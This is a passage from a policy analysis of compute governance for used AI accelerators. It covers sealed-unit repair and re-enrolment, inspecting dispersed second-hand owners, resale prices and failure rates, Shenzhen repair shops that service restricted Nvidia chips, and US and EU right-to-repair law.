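| The supplier replaces the whole sealed unit | A stock of spare units | Shortest | High if nobody may reopen the old unit |
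| The maker seals spare GPUs inside | Extra GPUs in every unit | Almost none | Low until the spares run out |
| An authority re-enrols the unit after service | A staffed enrolment service | Depends on the authority | Low |

Certification is probably the cheapest approach, but it requires trusting every workshop. If many certified repairers reseal units badly, a bad seal is poor evidence that any one of them took a bribe. A witness helps only if they can follow the repair, so the witness would have to be an electronics specialist rather than a guard. Auditors could watch by live video to save travel. Avellar and Grunewald propose such sessions for checking where chips are, but warn that owners might stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage.

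Whole-unit replacement is simple for a large company with a support contract. In a fleet of 10,000 GPUs sealed in groups of eight, the 0.45% rate would mean replacing about 44 units a year, taking some 354 GPUs out of service because of 45 faulty ones. The 309 working GPUs return to use if the factory can open and rebuild the units, but become scrap if the rules forbid reopening them.

Sealing nine GPUs in a unit that needs eight would cut the chance of having fewer than eight working GPUs within five years from 17% to about 2%, counting only GPU failures. But it would require 12.5% more GPUs. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a total cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% where regulations require it and 20% with high-level support. Spare GPUs on this scale would therefore probably need strong political backing. Larger units could share spares more efficiently, but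 an intruder who broke through a single barrier would reach more GPUs.

Re-enrolment means recording a repaired unit's new key, or recertifying its old one, so that the unit can prove its identity again, much as the bank reloads keys after maintenance. An authority can't safely do this on request alone, because someone who had altered a chip could make the same request. It needs evidence of what the repairer did, so re-enrolment works best with certified or witnessed repair. For used accelerators, the least wasteful combination would be small enclosures, serviceable parts outside them, and re-enrolment through certified workshops that accept customers without a support contract.

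Tamper response creates another risk for the second-hand trade. A device that destroys its secrets when it gets very cold is hard to ship by air, since aircraft holds can reach −40°C. Anderson reports buying security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. If the response also disabled the processor, a false alarm in transit could destroy an expensive accelerator.

### The case for evidence over resistance

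Ansari argues that governance doesn't need perfect tamper resistance. Protection has to make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and well-resourced private groups, and ensure that an attack by a state leaves traces inspectors can find later. The model is the IAEA, whose seals and cameras make it hard for a state to take nuclear material unnoticed, even though they don't physically prevent it.

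The argument depends on how many chips a state would have to alter. A state laboratory might alter a few, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to alter thousands one at a time. He is more worried that a state might compromise the supply chain, so that an entire production run leaves the factory with a hidden weakness.

Other proposals also support the emphasis on tamper evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates checking chips for tampering as easy if the chips are already tamper-evident. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes enclosures and security cameras among the devices that could monitor chips from outside, which avoids relying entirely on security features built into the chips.

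This argument is convincing for large data centres. Thousands of accelerators are in one building, cameras can monitor them between inspections, and the owner has a lot to lose if inspectors find a broken enclosure. Inspectors who find one altered unit can check the rest the same day.

### Evidence among scattered owners

The case is weaker once the same accelerators belong to small second owners. Suppose a data centre sells 10,000 GPUs to 1,250 buyers in lots of eight. Before the sale, inspectors could check a random sample of 300 in one building. Afterwards, a sample of the same size would take them to about 270 sites:

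1,250 × (1 − 0.97⁸) ≈ 270

Finding an altered GPU at one of those sites would also reveal little about the other 1,249 owners.

Governments are poorly equipped for that many visits. Avellar and Grunewald recommend reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports because they are costly and labour-intensive. They doubt that even the $450 million requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security in fiscal year 2027 would fully close its resource gap. Accredited private auditors could do some of the inspections, but no accreditation system exists yet.

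Physical evidence also becomes harder to interpret with each sale. If a third owner has a module with a broken seal, inspectors can't tell who broke it unless someone recorded the seal's condition at every handover. Buyers could make that record, but they may prefer not to look closely. Anderson observes that people who receive a suspicious banknote often try to pass it on without examining it, because finding a forgery would only cause them trouble. A buyer who has already paid for a module has a similar reason not to check the seal, unless a broken one entitles them to a refund.

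Aarne and Petrie accept that people could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they think the system could govern the most powerful models, which need far more. That is reasonable if small lots stay separate, but 95 lots of eight H100s together exceed the US threshold for a data centre serving restricted customers.

Owners could instead send randomly chosen chips to the inspectors, as CNAS proposed. Avellar and Grunewald would give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip, and suggest the Bureau lend them a replacement from a reserve stock. Trained staff could examine the chip more carefully than a visitor to a small server room could. The US offices receiving the chips would need secure storage and people who can recognise a substituted chip, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

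Enclosures that erase their keys when opened could reduce the need for visits or shipments. If an owner opened one, the chip could no longer sign its replies to a remote checker, which would detect the failure as easily in a server room with eight GPUs as in a large data centre. Existing accelerators would need retrofitted enclosures, and a chip might still fail to reply simply because it was switched off. The method would also treat opening the enclosure to fix a fault the same as opening it to evade the rules, until someone authorised to re-enrol the chip had examined the repair.

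## Market data on used accelerators and their useful life

How many accelerators end up with small second owners depends on who sells used ones, what they cost and how long they are worth running. Much of the published information comes from dealers, who gain from making the market look large and active.

### Sellers, buyers and lots

The largest sellers are cloud companies replacing older GPUs, according to *Used GPUs for AI*, an early 2026 survey of the trade by Philpot, the marketing director of the Bitcoin mining firm Luxor Technology. Businesses closing AI projects and Bitcoin miners leaving GPU work also sell. Sellers deal with buyers directly or go through IT asset disposition (ITAD) firms such as Procurri and resellers such as Alta Technologies. Refurbished H100s fetch 15 to 25 percentage points more than units sold as is, which gives dealers a reason to test what they buy. A dealer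 who has already powered up a module for testing could check its signed identity at little extra cost.

The main buyers of used accelerators are neoclouds, which can offer cheaper computing power if they pay less for hardware. Smaller companies, research institutions and firms in regions with little new supply also buy them. Academic demand for old chips remains strong. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that open AI papers will mention the A100, released in 2020, about 15,300 times this year, compared with 9,800 mentions of the H100 and its successor, the H200.

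Online marketplaces are starting to compete with brokers. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes one that opened in July and matches buyers' requests with suppliers it has vetted. A marketplace that recorded every trade could supply much of the data for a registry. But checking a supplier's stock or a buyer's ability to pay doesn't identify the buyer's ultimate parent company.

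Used accelerators are sold in lots that range from single cards to whole supercomputers. In October 2026 the dealer Core 4 Solutions offered 300 racks with 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Each A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the lot totals about 48 million, four times the US threshold for a data centre that serves restricted customers. If another American company bought the lot, neither company would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security.

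New chips can also reach the resale market. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers were offering thousands of B300s, one of NVIDIA's newest models, within days of the November rule on remote access. The chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule was intended to keep accelerators from certain users, but it also created a large stock that needed other buyers, and the seller of each lot has to check those buyers.

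### Asking prices

None of the used prices below comes from a record of completed sales. For new chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates average prices from NVIDIA's revenue, analysts and press reports. For used chips, some dealers publish price ranges, including Introl in *Secondary GPU Markets* (2025) and Standard Mobile Company in *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (April 2026). *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, an undated article by the vendor HOBI, puts H100-class units at $15,000 to $20,000. Laurent's *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) compares asking prices across several sales channels. The trading venue in Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* displays price levels that it labels illustrative. ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) gives a rough value of $24 million, or $2,500 each, for the GPUs in a used supercomputer listed on eBay.

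| Date | Item | Price per GPU | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | A100, new | $10,000–$15,000 | Estimated average | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | A100 40 GB, used | $8,000–$12,000 | Dealer's range | Introl |
| 2025 | A100 80 GB, used | $12,000–$18,000 | Dealer's range | Introl |
| Early 2026 | A100 40 GB, refurbished | $7,800 | Listing | Philpot |
| Early 2026 | A100s on a used eight-GPU baseboard | $1,800 | eBay listing | Philpot |
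| April 2026 | A100, used | $2,800–$4,500 | Dealer's range | Standard Mobile Company |
| August 2026 | A100 80 GB | $9,490 | Illustrative | Stoa |
| September 2026 | A100 40 GB, used | $2,000–$4,000 | Forum comment about eBay | Laurent |
| October 2026 | A100 40 GB, in a lot of 9,600 | $2,500 | Journalist's valuation | ServerNews |
| 2023 | H100, new | $27,000–$35,000 | Estimated average | Epoch AI |
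| Mid-2024 | H100, used or refurbished | Up to $50,000 | Reported peak | Philpot |
| 2025 | H100 or H200, new | $22,000–$30,000 | Estimated average | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | H100, in a used eight-GPU server | $18,750–$22,500 | Reported range | Philpot |
| August 2026 | H100 | $25,860 | Illustrative | Stoa |

The 40 GB A100 prices from 2026 alone differ by a factor of nearly four, partly because a tested card with a warranty is worth more than an unchecked used one. Surveys of listings also include too many overpriced cards, which stay on a website for months while cheap ones sell in a day. Several brokers may advertise the same lot, and large private deals never appear. Laurent warns that such figures do not establish a market-wide discount to new units. They also can't reliably show whether the A100 gained or lost value during 2026. The H100's fall in price from its 2024 peak is clearer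 because it is much larger than the spread between sources.

Rents are a better guide, because cloud companies publish rates that customers can pay. An H100 rented for $7 to $10 an hour in 2023 and $2 to $4 by late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rebound in 2026, with customers booking all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Most observers had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. MPAK (2026), in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin*, reported in September that B200s, an earlier Blackwell model than the B300, were selling for more than at their launch a year earlier.

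Prices also depend on the buyer's country. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. The November rule then pushed rents in opposite directions. The hourly rent for a B300 fell in the United States from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, but rose in China by almost 10% from mid-November, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which relays a *South China Morning Post* report. Resellers in Shenzhen said that B300s were sold out and buyers were turning to H200s, H100s and even A100s.

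### Loans, leases and repossession

AI cloud companies often borrow money to buy accelerators. CoreWeave, one of the largest, borrowed $2.3 billion against its NVIDIA chips in 2023. In a typical deal, the company puts the chips into a subsidiary, which takes out the loan and pledges them as security. The chips stay in their racks, but the lender has a strong interest in where they are. It can demand a list of serial numbers and forbid the borrower from moving the chips without consent. While the loan lasts, that list is a kind of private registry, although no authority can see it.

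American lenders usually file a public notice of their claim, so a buyer can check whether a dealer has pledged its stock. But the notice may describe the collateral as all of the borrower's assets, without identifying individual chips.

If the borrower defaults, the lender may take over the subsidiary that holds the chips. The chips then stay where they are, under the same company name, but the company has a new ultimate parent. US export rules depend partly on where the parent has its headquarters, so a registry that recorded only the holder's name would miss the change of parent.

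The lender may instead seize the chips and sell them, usually without a warranty. The buyer might get the serial numbers from the loan papers, but is less likely to learn which modules a workshop had repaired or who had rented them, since the staff who knew may have left when the borrower ran out of money. The missing rental history matters more now that the November rule has made past tenants legally relevant.

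Under a lease, a chip's owner and its user are different from the start. In a sale and leaseback, a cloud company sells chips to a leasing company and rents them back while continuing to use them. The owner changes, but the location, user and purpose do not, so a sale and leaseback outside the United States would probably not count as an in-country transfer under US law. When the lease ends, the leasing company receives chips it has never operated. It knows when it bought them and who leased them, which is more than the third owner of a server usually knows, but it has a repair history only if the contract required one.

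Philpot does not list lenders or leasing companies among the sellers, and the share of used accelerators that comes from repossessions is unknown. That share could rise suddenly if rental prices fell sharply, because several borrowers might default at once and their lenders would all be selling in a weak market. A registry would then have to process its largest transfers from the sellers who knew least about the chips.

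### Failure and replacement rates

The most quoted failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Meta attributed 148 of 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs. Philpot converts this into a failure rate of roughly 9% a year, but the 148 interruptions alone give a lower figure:

148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 6% a year

The figure reaches 9% only if it includes another 72 interruptions that Meta attributed to GPU memory. Meta counted interruptions to a training run, and a GPU that interrupts a run may work again after a restart or repair.

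The American supercomputing centre's rate of about 0.45% a year counts physical replacements, so it is a better measure than Meta's rate of how many chips leave service. CNAS's estimate of 5% lies between the two, but it is based on an older supercomputer whose GPUs failed at about 28% a year. A registry that expected Meta's rate would accept far too many write-offs if the true rate were close to the supercomputing centre's.

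Even the highest of the modern rates would leave most chips working for years. If the rate stayed constant, the share still working after six years would be:

at 0.45% a year: 0.9955⁶ ≈ 97%

at 5% a year: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

at 9% a year: 0.91⁶ ≈ 57%

Old chips may fail more often than new ones, and neither log covers chips after resale. But unless failure rates rise steeply with age, owners retire most accelerators because they want something better, so most retired chips still work.

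### Accounting life and working life

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life, so a longer estimate raises reported yearly profit. Between 2020 and 2024 the largest cloud companies raised their estimates from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly. The change lowered its net income by $677 million over nine months. In the same quarter Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion. Among neoclouds, Nebius uses four years, Lambda five and CoreWeave six.

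The investor Michael Burry argues that the true economic life of accelerators is only two or three years, and that the industry will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry has bet against NVIDIA's shares, so he would profit if others agreed with him. The investor Gavin Baker, by contrast, has suggested that useful lives of four or five years may turn out to be eight to ten.

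Records of actual service support the longer estimates. Microsoft Azure retired its machines with K80, P100 and P40 GPUs in 2023, seven to nine years after NVIDIA launched those models. It retired its V100 machines in September 2025, after about seven and a half years. These figures are upper limits because they count from each model's launch, and a V100 installed in 2020 would have worked for only five years. When early contracts for CoreWeave's H100s expired, customers rebooked the GPUs at 95% of the original price, which also suggests a long life. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years.

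A chip's accounting life is a poor guide to when it will reach the second-hand market. A company may sell a three-year-old chip that is still on its books to free up electricity for a faster one, or keep running a chip that it wrote off years ago. Officials predicting the supply of used accelerators would learn more from rental prices and power shortages than from annual reports.

### When an A100 stops being worth its electricity

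A company that already owns an A100 should keep running it as long as its electricity costs less than getting the same output from a new chip. One GPU in a GB200 rack has about the same computing power as eight A100s. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and a GB200 GPU about 1,200, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The tariff used below is an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The new GPU is priced at $46,500, which covers its share of the rack and is the middle of a range that Epoch AI takes from SemiAnalysis.

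| | Eight A100s, already owned | One new GB200 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 39,936 TPP | About 40,000 TPP |
| Power draw with overheads | 6.4 kW | 2.4 kW |
| Electricity per year | $4,485 | $1,682 |
| Purchase price spread over five years | None | $9,300 |
| Total per year | $4,485 | $10,982 |
| Per A100's worth of output | $561 | $1,373 |

The old chips use nearly three times as much electricity but are still much cheaper to keep than to replace. That changes as new chips improve. CNAS put the improvement in performance per dollar at a doubling roughly every two years. If the whole yearly cost of new hardware fell at that pace, it would drop below the A100's electricity bill after:

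2 × log₂(1,373 ÷ 561) ≈ 2.6 years

The owner would then switch the A100 off in 2029, nine years after the model's release. At 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same calculation gives about one year. Cheap electricity therefore makes a chip worth running for much longer, so used accelerators should tend to move to places that have it.

A buyer also has to recover the purchase price. The saving starts at $812 a year and shrinks to nothing over 2.6 years, for a total of about $900. A used A100 is therefore worth at most that much to anyone who can easily get new GB200s. Almost every price in the table is far higher, even the $2,500 valuation for a lot of 9,600.

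Part of the explanation is that TPP overstates the advantage of newer chips. The speed at which a chip can read its memory often limits how fast a model generates text. An H100 reads its memory only about 1.7 times as fast as an 80 GB A100, although its TPP is more than three times as high. In an example from Philpot, an A100 rents for $1.49 an hour and an H100 for $2.99. At those prices, the A100 is cheaper for work limited by memory speed.

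Shortage probably explains more. A small company may be unable to buy a few GB200 GPUs, because NVIDIA sells them in racks of 72 and large customers are ahead in the queue, so its realistic alternative is to rent. At $1.29 an hour, the lowest rate Philpot reports for an A100, a $7,800 card would repay its price after about 6,400 hours, or nine months of constant use. The real period would be longer, because this estimate leaves out staff, the server and idle time, but such a buyer can still rationally pay many times $900.

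### The same chip for a buyer who cannot get new ones

For a buyer in China, the alternative to an old chip may be the black market, where a B300 server reportedly costs $3 million. Philpot gave about $500,000 as the ordinary price of a new one in early 2026. The black-market price is $375,000 per GPU if the server has eight, or $75,000 a year over five years, for about as much output as 7.2 A100s. An A100's worth of output then costs around $10,400 a year, compared with $561 for the electricity to run an A100. Even if black-market prices halved every two years, the gap would take more than eight years to close:

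2 × log₂(10,400 ÷ 561) ≈ 8.4 years

The $82,000 server also makes sense in these terms. If it holds eight A100s, each costs $10,250 and saves nearly $9,900 a year compared with a smuggled B300. A chip close to retirement in Texas can therefore still be a good investment in Shenzhen, and anyone willing to move it can profit from the price difference.

Each improvement in Chinese accelerators lowers what a Chinese buyer should pay for an old American one. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips. American policy could also lower that price, since President Trump has said that sales of Blackwell chips to China might be allowed in two or three years.

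### Whether old chips still matter

Older generations still supply a substantial but shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had shipped 4.3 million H100s and H200s by October 2025, not counting versions made for China. That is a little under 30% of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. The share has probably fallen since, because the B300 already made up most of the computing power NVIDIA was selling.

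The A100's share is much smaller. NVIDIA earned $11.3 billion from computing products in the financial year to January 2023, when the A100 was still its main AI chip. At about $12,000 each, that would be some 900,000 A100s, or 2% of the world total, and A100s sold in other years might double the figure. Similarly, A100s supply just under 2% of the computing power in the public clusters that Air Street Press tracked to July 2026, while chips of the H100's generation supply about 60%. The 60% figure is surely too high for the world, because the index includes only about a tenth of the H100s and H200s that NVIDIA has sold.

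Those who think retired chips will soon be unimportant expect these shares to keep falling. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year, the H100 generation's share would drop from 30% to below 4% after three years, even if every chip kept working. Prices might fall as fast. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that chips move smoothly from demanding to simpler work only while there are enough buyers for them. It compares used GPUs with used Teslas, which lost 25–30% of their value a year after Tesla cut the price of new cars, and notes that a new generation of GPUs comes out every 12 to 18 months. On this view, a regulator with few inspectors should monitor new chips rather than old ones.

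The opposing argument is that the legal threshold does not rise as chips improve. The October 2023 rule set its main threshold for data centre chips at 4,800 TPP. An A100, at 4,992, is just above it and will still be above it in 2035 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security raises it. CNAS observed that a fixed threshold also covers more new models every year. The stock of chips that dealers must screen therefore grows, even as the oldest of them become a tiny share of world computing power.

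Old chips also remain useful in large numbers. Running at 40% of their rated speed, a common assumption for large training runs, the 9,600 A100s on eBay would perform:

9,600 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

At that speed they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about ten days and reach 10²⁵, the size of run that Shavit wanted inspectors to catch, in just over three months. Electricity for the longer run would cost about $1.4 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small compared with the $59.7 million asking price. Inefficient chips seriously handicap a business competing on price, but they matter much less to a government that wants a particular model.

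Barnett adds that a large enough number of untracked chips could undermine restrictions even if most computing power stayed in a few known data centres. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The estimates Barnett cites range from 3 to 60 times less each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, three years from now 9,600 A100s could do what would take 27 times as many today. Once someone has trained a model on a large cluster, a handful of GPUs may be enough to run it.

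The two sides disagree partly because they have different aims. Export controls are mostly meant to keep a rival behind the leading AI companies, so the relevant measure is old chips' share of total computing power. By that measure, A100s will hardly matter by 2030, because the leading companies benefit from the same advances on far better hardware. The treaty proposals mostly aim to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed level of danger. The absolute number of old chips matters for that aim, since they become more useful for training such a model every year. It would therefore be consistent to relax export rules for the A100 while still entering it in a treaty's registry.

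Far more chips will reach this market later in the decade. Philpot estimates that the largest cloud companies spend more than $300 billion a year on GPUs at an average price of about $35,000, which implies more than 8 million GPUs a year. Philpot expects the hardware now going into service to reach the second-hand market between 2028 and 2030. If 1% of one year's purchases went missing during resale, that would be more than 80,000 chips, most of them faster than an H100.

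## Reports from repair shops and the law on repair

How long an accelerator stays on the market depends partly on whether anyone will fix it. NVIDIA usually replaces defective GPUs during the warranty period, which is normally three years. It cannot legally do this for restricted chips in China, where independent firms repair them instead.

### Shenzhen's repair firms

The main account of the repair trade in banned Nvidia chips in China is a July 2025 Reuters investigation, which BNN Bloomberg published as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. Two firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen companies offered these repairs. Both said they mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and other chips.

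| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier business | Repairing gaming GPUs for 15 years | Renting out GPUs |
| Began repairing AI chips | Late 2024 | 2025 |
| AI chips repaired | Up to 500 a month | Up to 200 a month |
| Fee per repair | 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–$2,800) | About 10% of the GPU's original price |

The first firm's owners set up a new company for the AI work. Its social media advertising shows a test room that can hold 256 servers, where staff simulate a customer's data centre to check repairs. The other figures come from the firms themselves. Repairing these chips is legal in China, but the sources asked Reuters not to name them because they feared attention from American or Chinese authorities. They may have exaggerated, although anonymous firms would gain little publicity from doing so.

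At full capacity, the two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, and that some H100s and A100s in China had been working around the clock for years. The number of chips needed to keep both firms busy would then be:

one repair every two years: 8,400 × 2 = 16,800 chips

one repair every five years: 8,400 × 5 = 42,000 chips

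At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, it would take nearly 1.9 million chips to produce the number of repairs implied by the Reuters figures, an implausibly large number to have been smuggled. Either chips in China break down much more often, or the firms were working well below capacity. Repairs and replacements also measure different things, because a shop counts fixing a broken fan as a repair, while a data centre would not replace a GPU for that. The Reuters figures show that a repair trade exists, but they are a poor guide to how many restricted chips have reached China.

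No later count of repairs appears to be public, but the incentive to repair has probably grown because new chips have become so expensive. In mid-2025, traders told Reuters that a server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000) in China. In November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million for the newer B300 servers, five to six times the American price.

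### Whether refusing service shortens a chip's life

An NVIDIA spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair firms' business is evidence against both claims. Even at the first firm's highest price, a repair would cost about a quarter of the roughly $10,250 that a used A100 could sell for in China in June 2026.

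Refusing service still removes some chips from use, because an owner in China loses the chip if the repair fails, while a customer elsewhere who returns a faulty GPU under warranty usually gets a working one back. How many chips this removes depends on how often repairs succeed, and none of the firms has published a success rate. The figures below assume, for illustration, that shops fix 80% of the chips that break down.

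| Chips that break down each year | Still working after six years without repair | Still working after six years with repair |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 26% | 78% |
| One in two | 2% | 53% |

If repairs succeed anywhere near that often, independent shops undo most of the effect of NVIDIA's refusal. Export controls that depend on restricted chips wearing out would then take much longer to work than the failure rates suggest.

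Refusing to service smuggled chips also deprives regulators of information. NVIDIA's returns process produces diagnostic logs and serial numbers, whereas a repair shop in Shenzhen has no reason to report its work to anyone outside China. But if the United States let NVIDIA service these chips, the users it wants to exclude would get working replacements. Many owners would probably not use the service anyway, because sending in a smuggled chip would reveal where it was.

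### Salvaged chips and rebuilt boards

Repair shops also reuse parts from hardware they cannot fix. The hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus travelled through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan for *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), a video later published as text. It found independent shops that salvaged valuable silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs and built cards with more memory than NVIDIA's own versions. It describes the shops as ordinary repair shops that sometimes work on export-controlled GPUs, not as part of a smuggling network.

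In ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, Gamers Nexus editor Steve Burke says repair shops can keep export-controlled GPUs in use at little expense because the chip itself rarely fails. He says the fault is usually in a small component on the board that may cost three cents to replace. This fits gaming cards better than accelerators. A gaming card's memory chips sit separately on the board, but an H100's memory shares a package with the die and is much harder to replace. Memory faults were also common in Meta's Llama 3 training run.

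Burke came across one accelerator, at a university, that appeared to have been assembled from parts of defective or spare units, but one example is not enough to tell how common such accelerators are.

Some firms rebuild cards in much larger numbers. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video, posted on the Chinese site Bilibili, of a factory that moves processors and memory from gaming cards onto new boards designed for servers. The video shows shelves of cards awaiting conversion but does not establish how many the factory produces. Converted cards might also fall outside the *Chip Security Act*, because its June text covers products that their makers design or market for data centres, and NVIDIA markets the RTX 5090 to gamers.

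Boards stripped of their chips sometimes go back on sale. In Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip*, a repairer opens a customer's second-hand card and finds no processor or memory. He says his shop often receives such cards. TweakTown (2026) reports a similar case in which an RTX 4080's heat sink, thermal pads and backplate appeared intact. It notes that rising memory prices give scrappers a reason to resell chips separately from their boards. Both cases involve gaming cards, and neither source documents an AI accelerator with its chips missing.

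### What rework does to a registry

The effect of rework on a registry depends on whether it records the board's serial number or the die's key.

| What happened | Record based on the board's serial number | Record based on a key in the die |
|---|---|---|
| A repairer replaced a small board component | Correct | Correct |
| A die moved from a dead board to another NVIDIA board | Identifies the wrong chip | Correct |
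| A die moved to a board that NVIDIA did not make | Follows the old board | Correct |
| Someone kept or sold the empty board | Shows a chip that is not there | The empty board cannot answer a challenge |

The last case matters most for inspections. An inspector who scans bar codes in a storeroom would count an empty board as an accelerator, so with 100 empty boards, the inspector could fail to notice that 100 chips are missing. An owner could also scrap a board and truthfully report that its serial number no longer exists, while the die from that board is still running elsewhere.

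An inspector would find empty boards by powering up each unit and having it sign a challenge. This works for H100s and newer GPUs, which NVIDIA's attestation service supports. For an A100, the inspector may only be able to start the card and read its identifiers through software. That shows that the card contains a working GPU, but it may not show which one if the software reads the identifiers from the board.

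A registry could reduce these errors by recording each board's serial number with its die's key. A workshop that moved a die would report the new pair, and a pair that didn't match the registry would prompt questions even if both numbers were genuine. Workshops that handle smuggled chips would not report anything, but reporting would let legitimate refurbishers, who also move parts, distinguish themselves from smugglers.

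### What right-to-repair laws cover

Regulators who want repair shops to report their work must deal with laws that promote independent repair. Right-to-repair laws generally require manufacturers to give owners and independent shops the parts, tools and documentation that the manufacturers' own repairers use. In the United States, most are state laws. In April 2026 the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, counted nine states with such laws: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Texas and Washington. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) lists eight, leaving out Connecticut and Kansas but including Massachusetts, whose best-known repair law covers cars. Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026) names Texas, Connecticut and Kansas as the states with new laws.

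Most of these laws would help the owner of an AI server very little. According to the Consumer Technology Association, only Colorado's law covers technology used in critical infrastructure, which the association takes to include data centres. The repair company iFixit, the association's opponent in this debate, agrees that Colorado's law is unusually broad. iFixit's *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* says that the law applies to data centre servers. Minnesota's law also covers business equipment, but it exempts "critical infrastructure", a term it does not define. iFixit fears that a manufacturer could apply this exemption to anything connected to the internet.

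Colorado's repair law has covered electronics since 1 January 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right to Repair Digital Electronic Equipment* limits the law to equipment made, and first sold or used in the state, on or after 1 July 2021. H100s are recent enough to qualify, but some early A100s are not. The exemptions include medical devices other than powered wheelchairs, video game consoles, and certain energy and security equipment.

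Colorado's law also restricts parts pairing, the use of software to reject or limit parts the manufacturer has not approved. Manufacturers may not use pairing to stop an owner or independent repairer from installing or enabling a replacement part, or to reduce the equipment's performance. The restriction applies only to equipment made, and first sold or used in Colorado, after 1 January 2026, so it probably does not help the owners of most H100s. Oregon has a similar ban.

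Whether manufacturers will comply is uncertain. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (August 2026) reported that no state had enforced its law. The first lawsuit, in Colorado, followed within days. Breaking Colorado's law counts as a deceptive trade practice, but no court has yet decided what the law requires of a maker of AI servers. The law entitles independent repair shops only to what the manufacturer's own repairers have. If those repairers replace whole modules, an independent shop might be able to buy a module but not the diagrams needed to repair one.

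The European Union regulates repair partly through its 2024 directive on the repair of goods, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026. The directive requires manufacturers to repair listed products on request and bars them from using hardware or software to obstruct repair without a legitimate and objective reason. Servers are listed, but the directive protects consumers, so a data centre operator cannot demand a repair under it.

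The EU's 2019 ecodesign regulation for servers does more for business buyers. It bars fastenings and seals that prevent people from removing processors, motherboards or graphics cards for repair or reuse. It exempts several kinds of server, such as those with more than four processor sockets, but an eight-GPU machine typically has only two. A manufacturer that permanently sealed several GPUs inside a tamper-proof enclosure might therefore have trouble selling the server in Europe.

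The same regulation requires manufacturers to keep firmware available for at least eight years after the last unit of a model goes on sale, and to provide security updates for free. These requirements could help second owners who need new firmware to pass a location check, though it is unclear whether a location feature would count as a security update.

### Colorado's argument over critical infrastructure

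In 2026 Colorado's legislature considered removing much of the right-to-repair protection for data centres. The bill would have exempted information technology intended for use in critical infrastructure (Colorado General Assembly, *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair*, 2026). The Senate passed it by 22 votes to 13 on 16 April, but a House committee voted 7–4 against sending it forward on 27 April, and the bill died.

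The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The state attorney general could review whether a product qualified, partly by considering whether businesses and governments bought it under contract rather than in shops. Most AI servers would easily meet that condition. Representative Chad Clifford, a co-sponsor, told the committee that he had supported right-to-repair laws before and was not trying to create loopholes (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

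The Consumer Technology Association argued on security grounds that the existing law gives repair information, parts and tools to anyone, including people who want to harm vital systems. It said that communications networks connect to emergency services and the power grid, so malicious firmware in one could affect the others. The legislature had already exempted some energy and safety equipment in 2024, and the association wanted it to exempt other vital systems too. Its letter cited no attack that had begun with repair materials.

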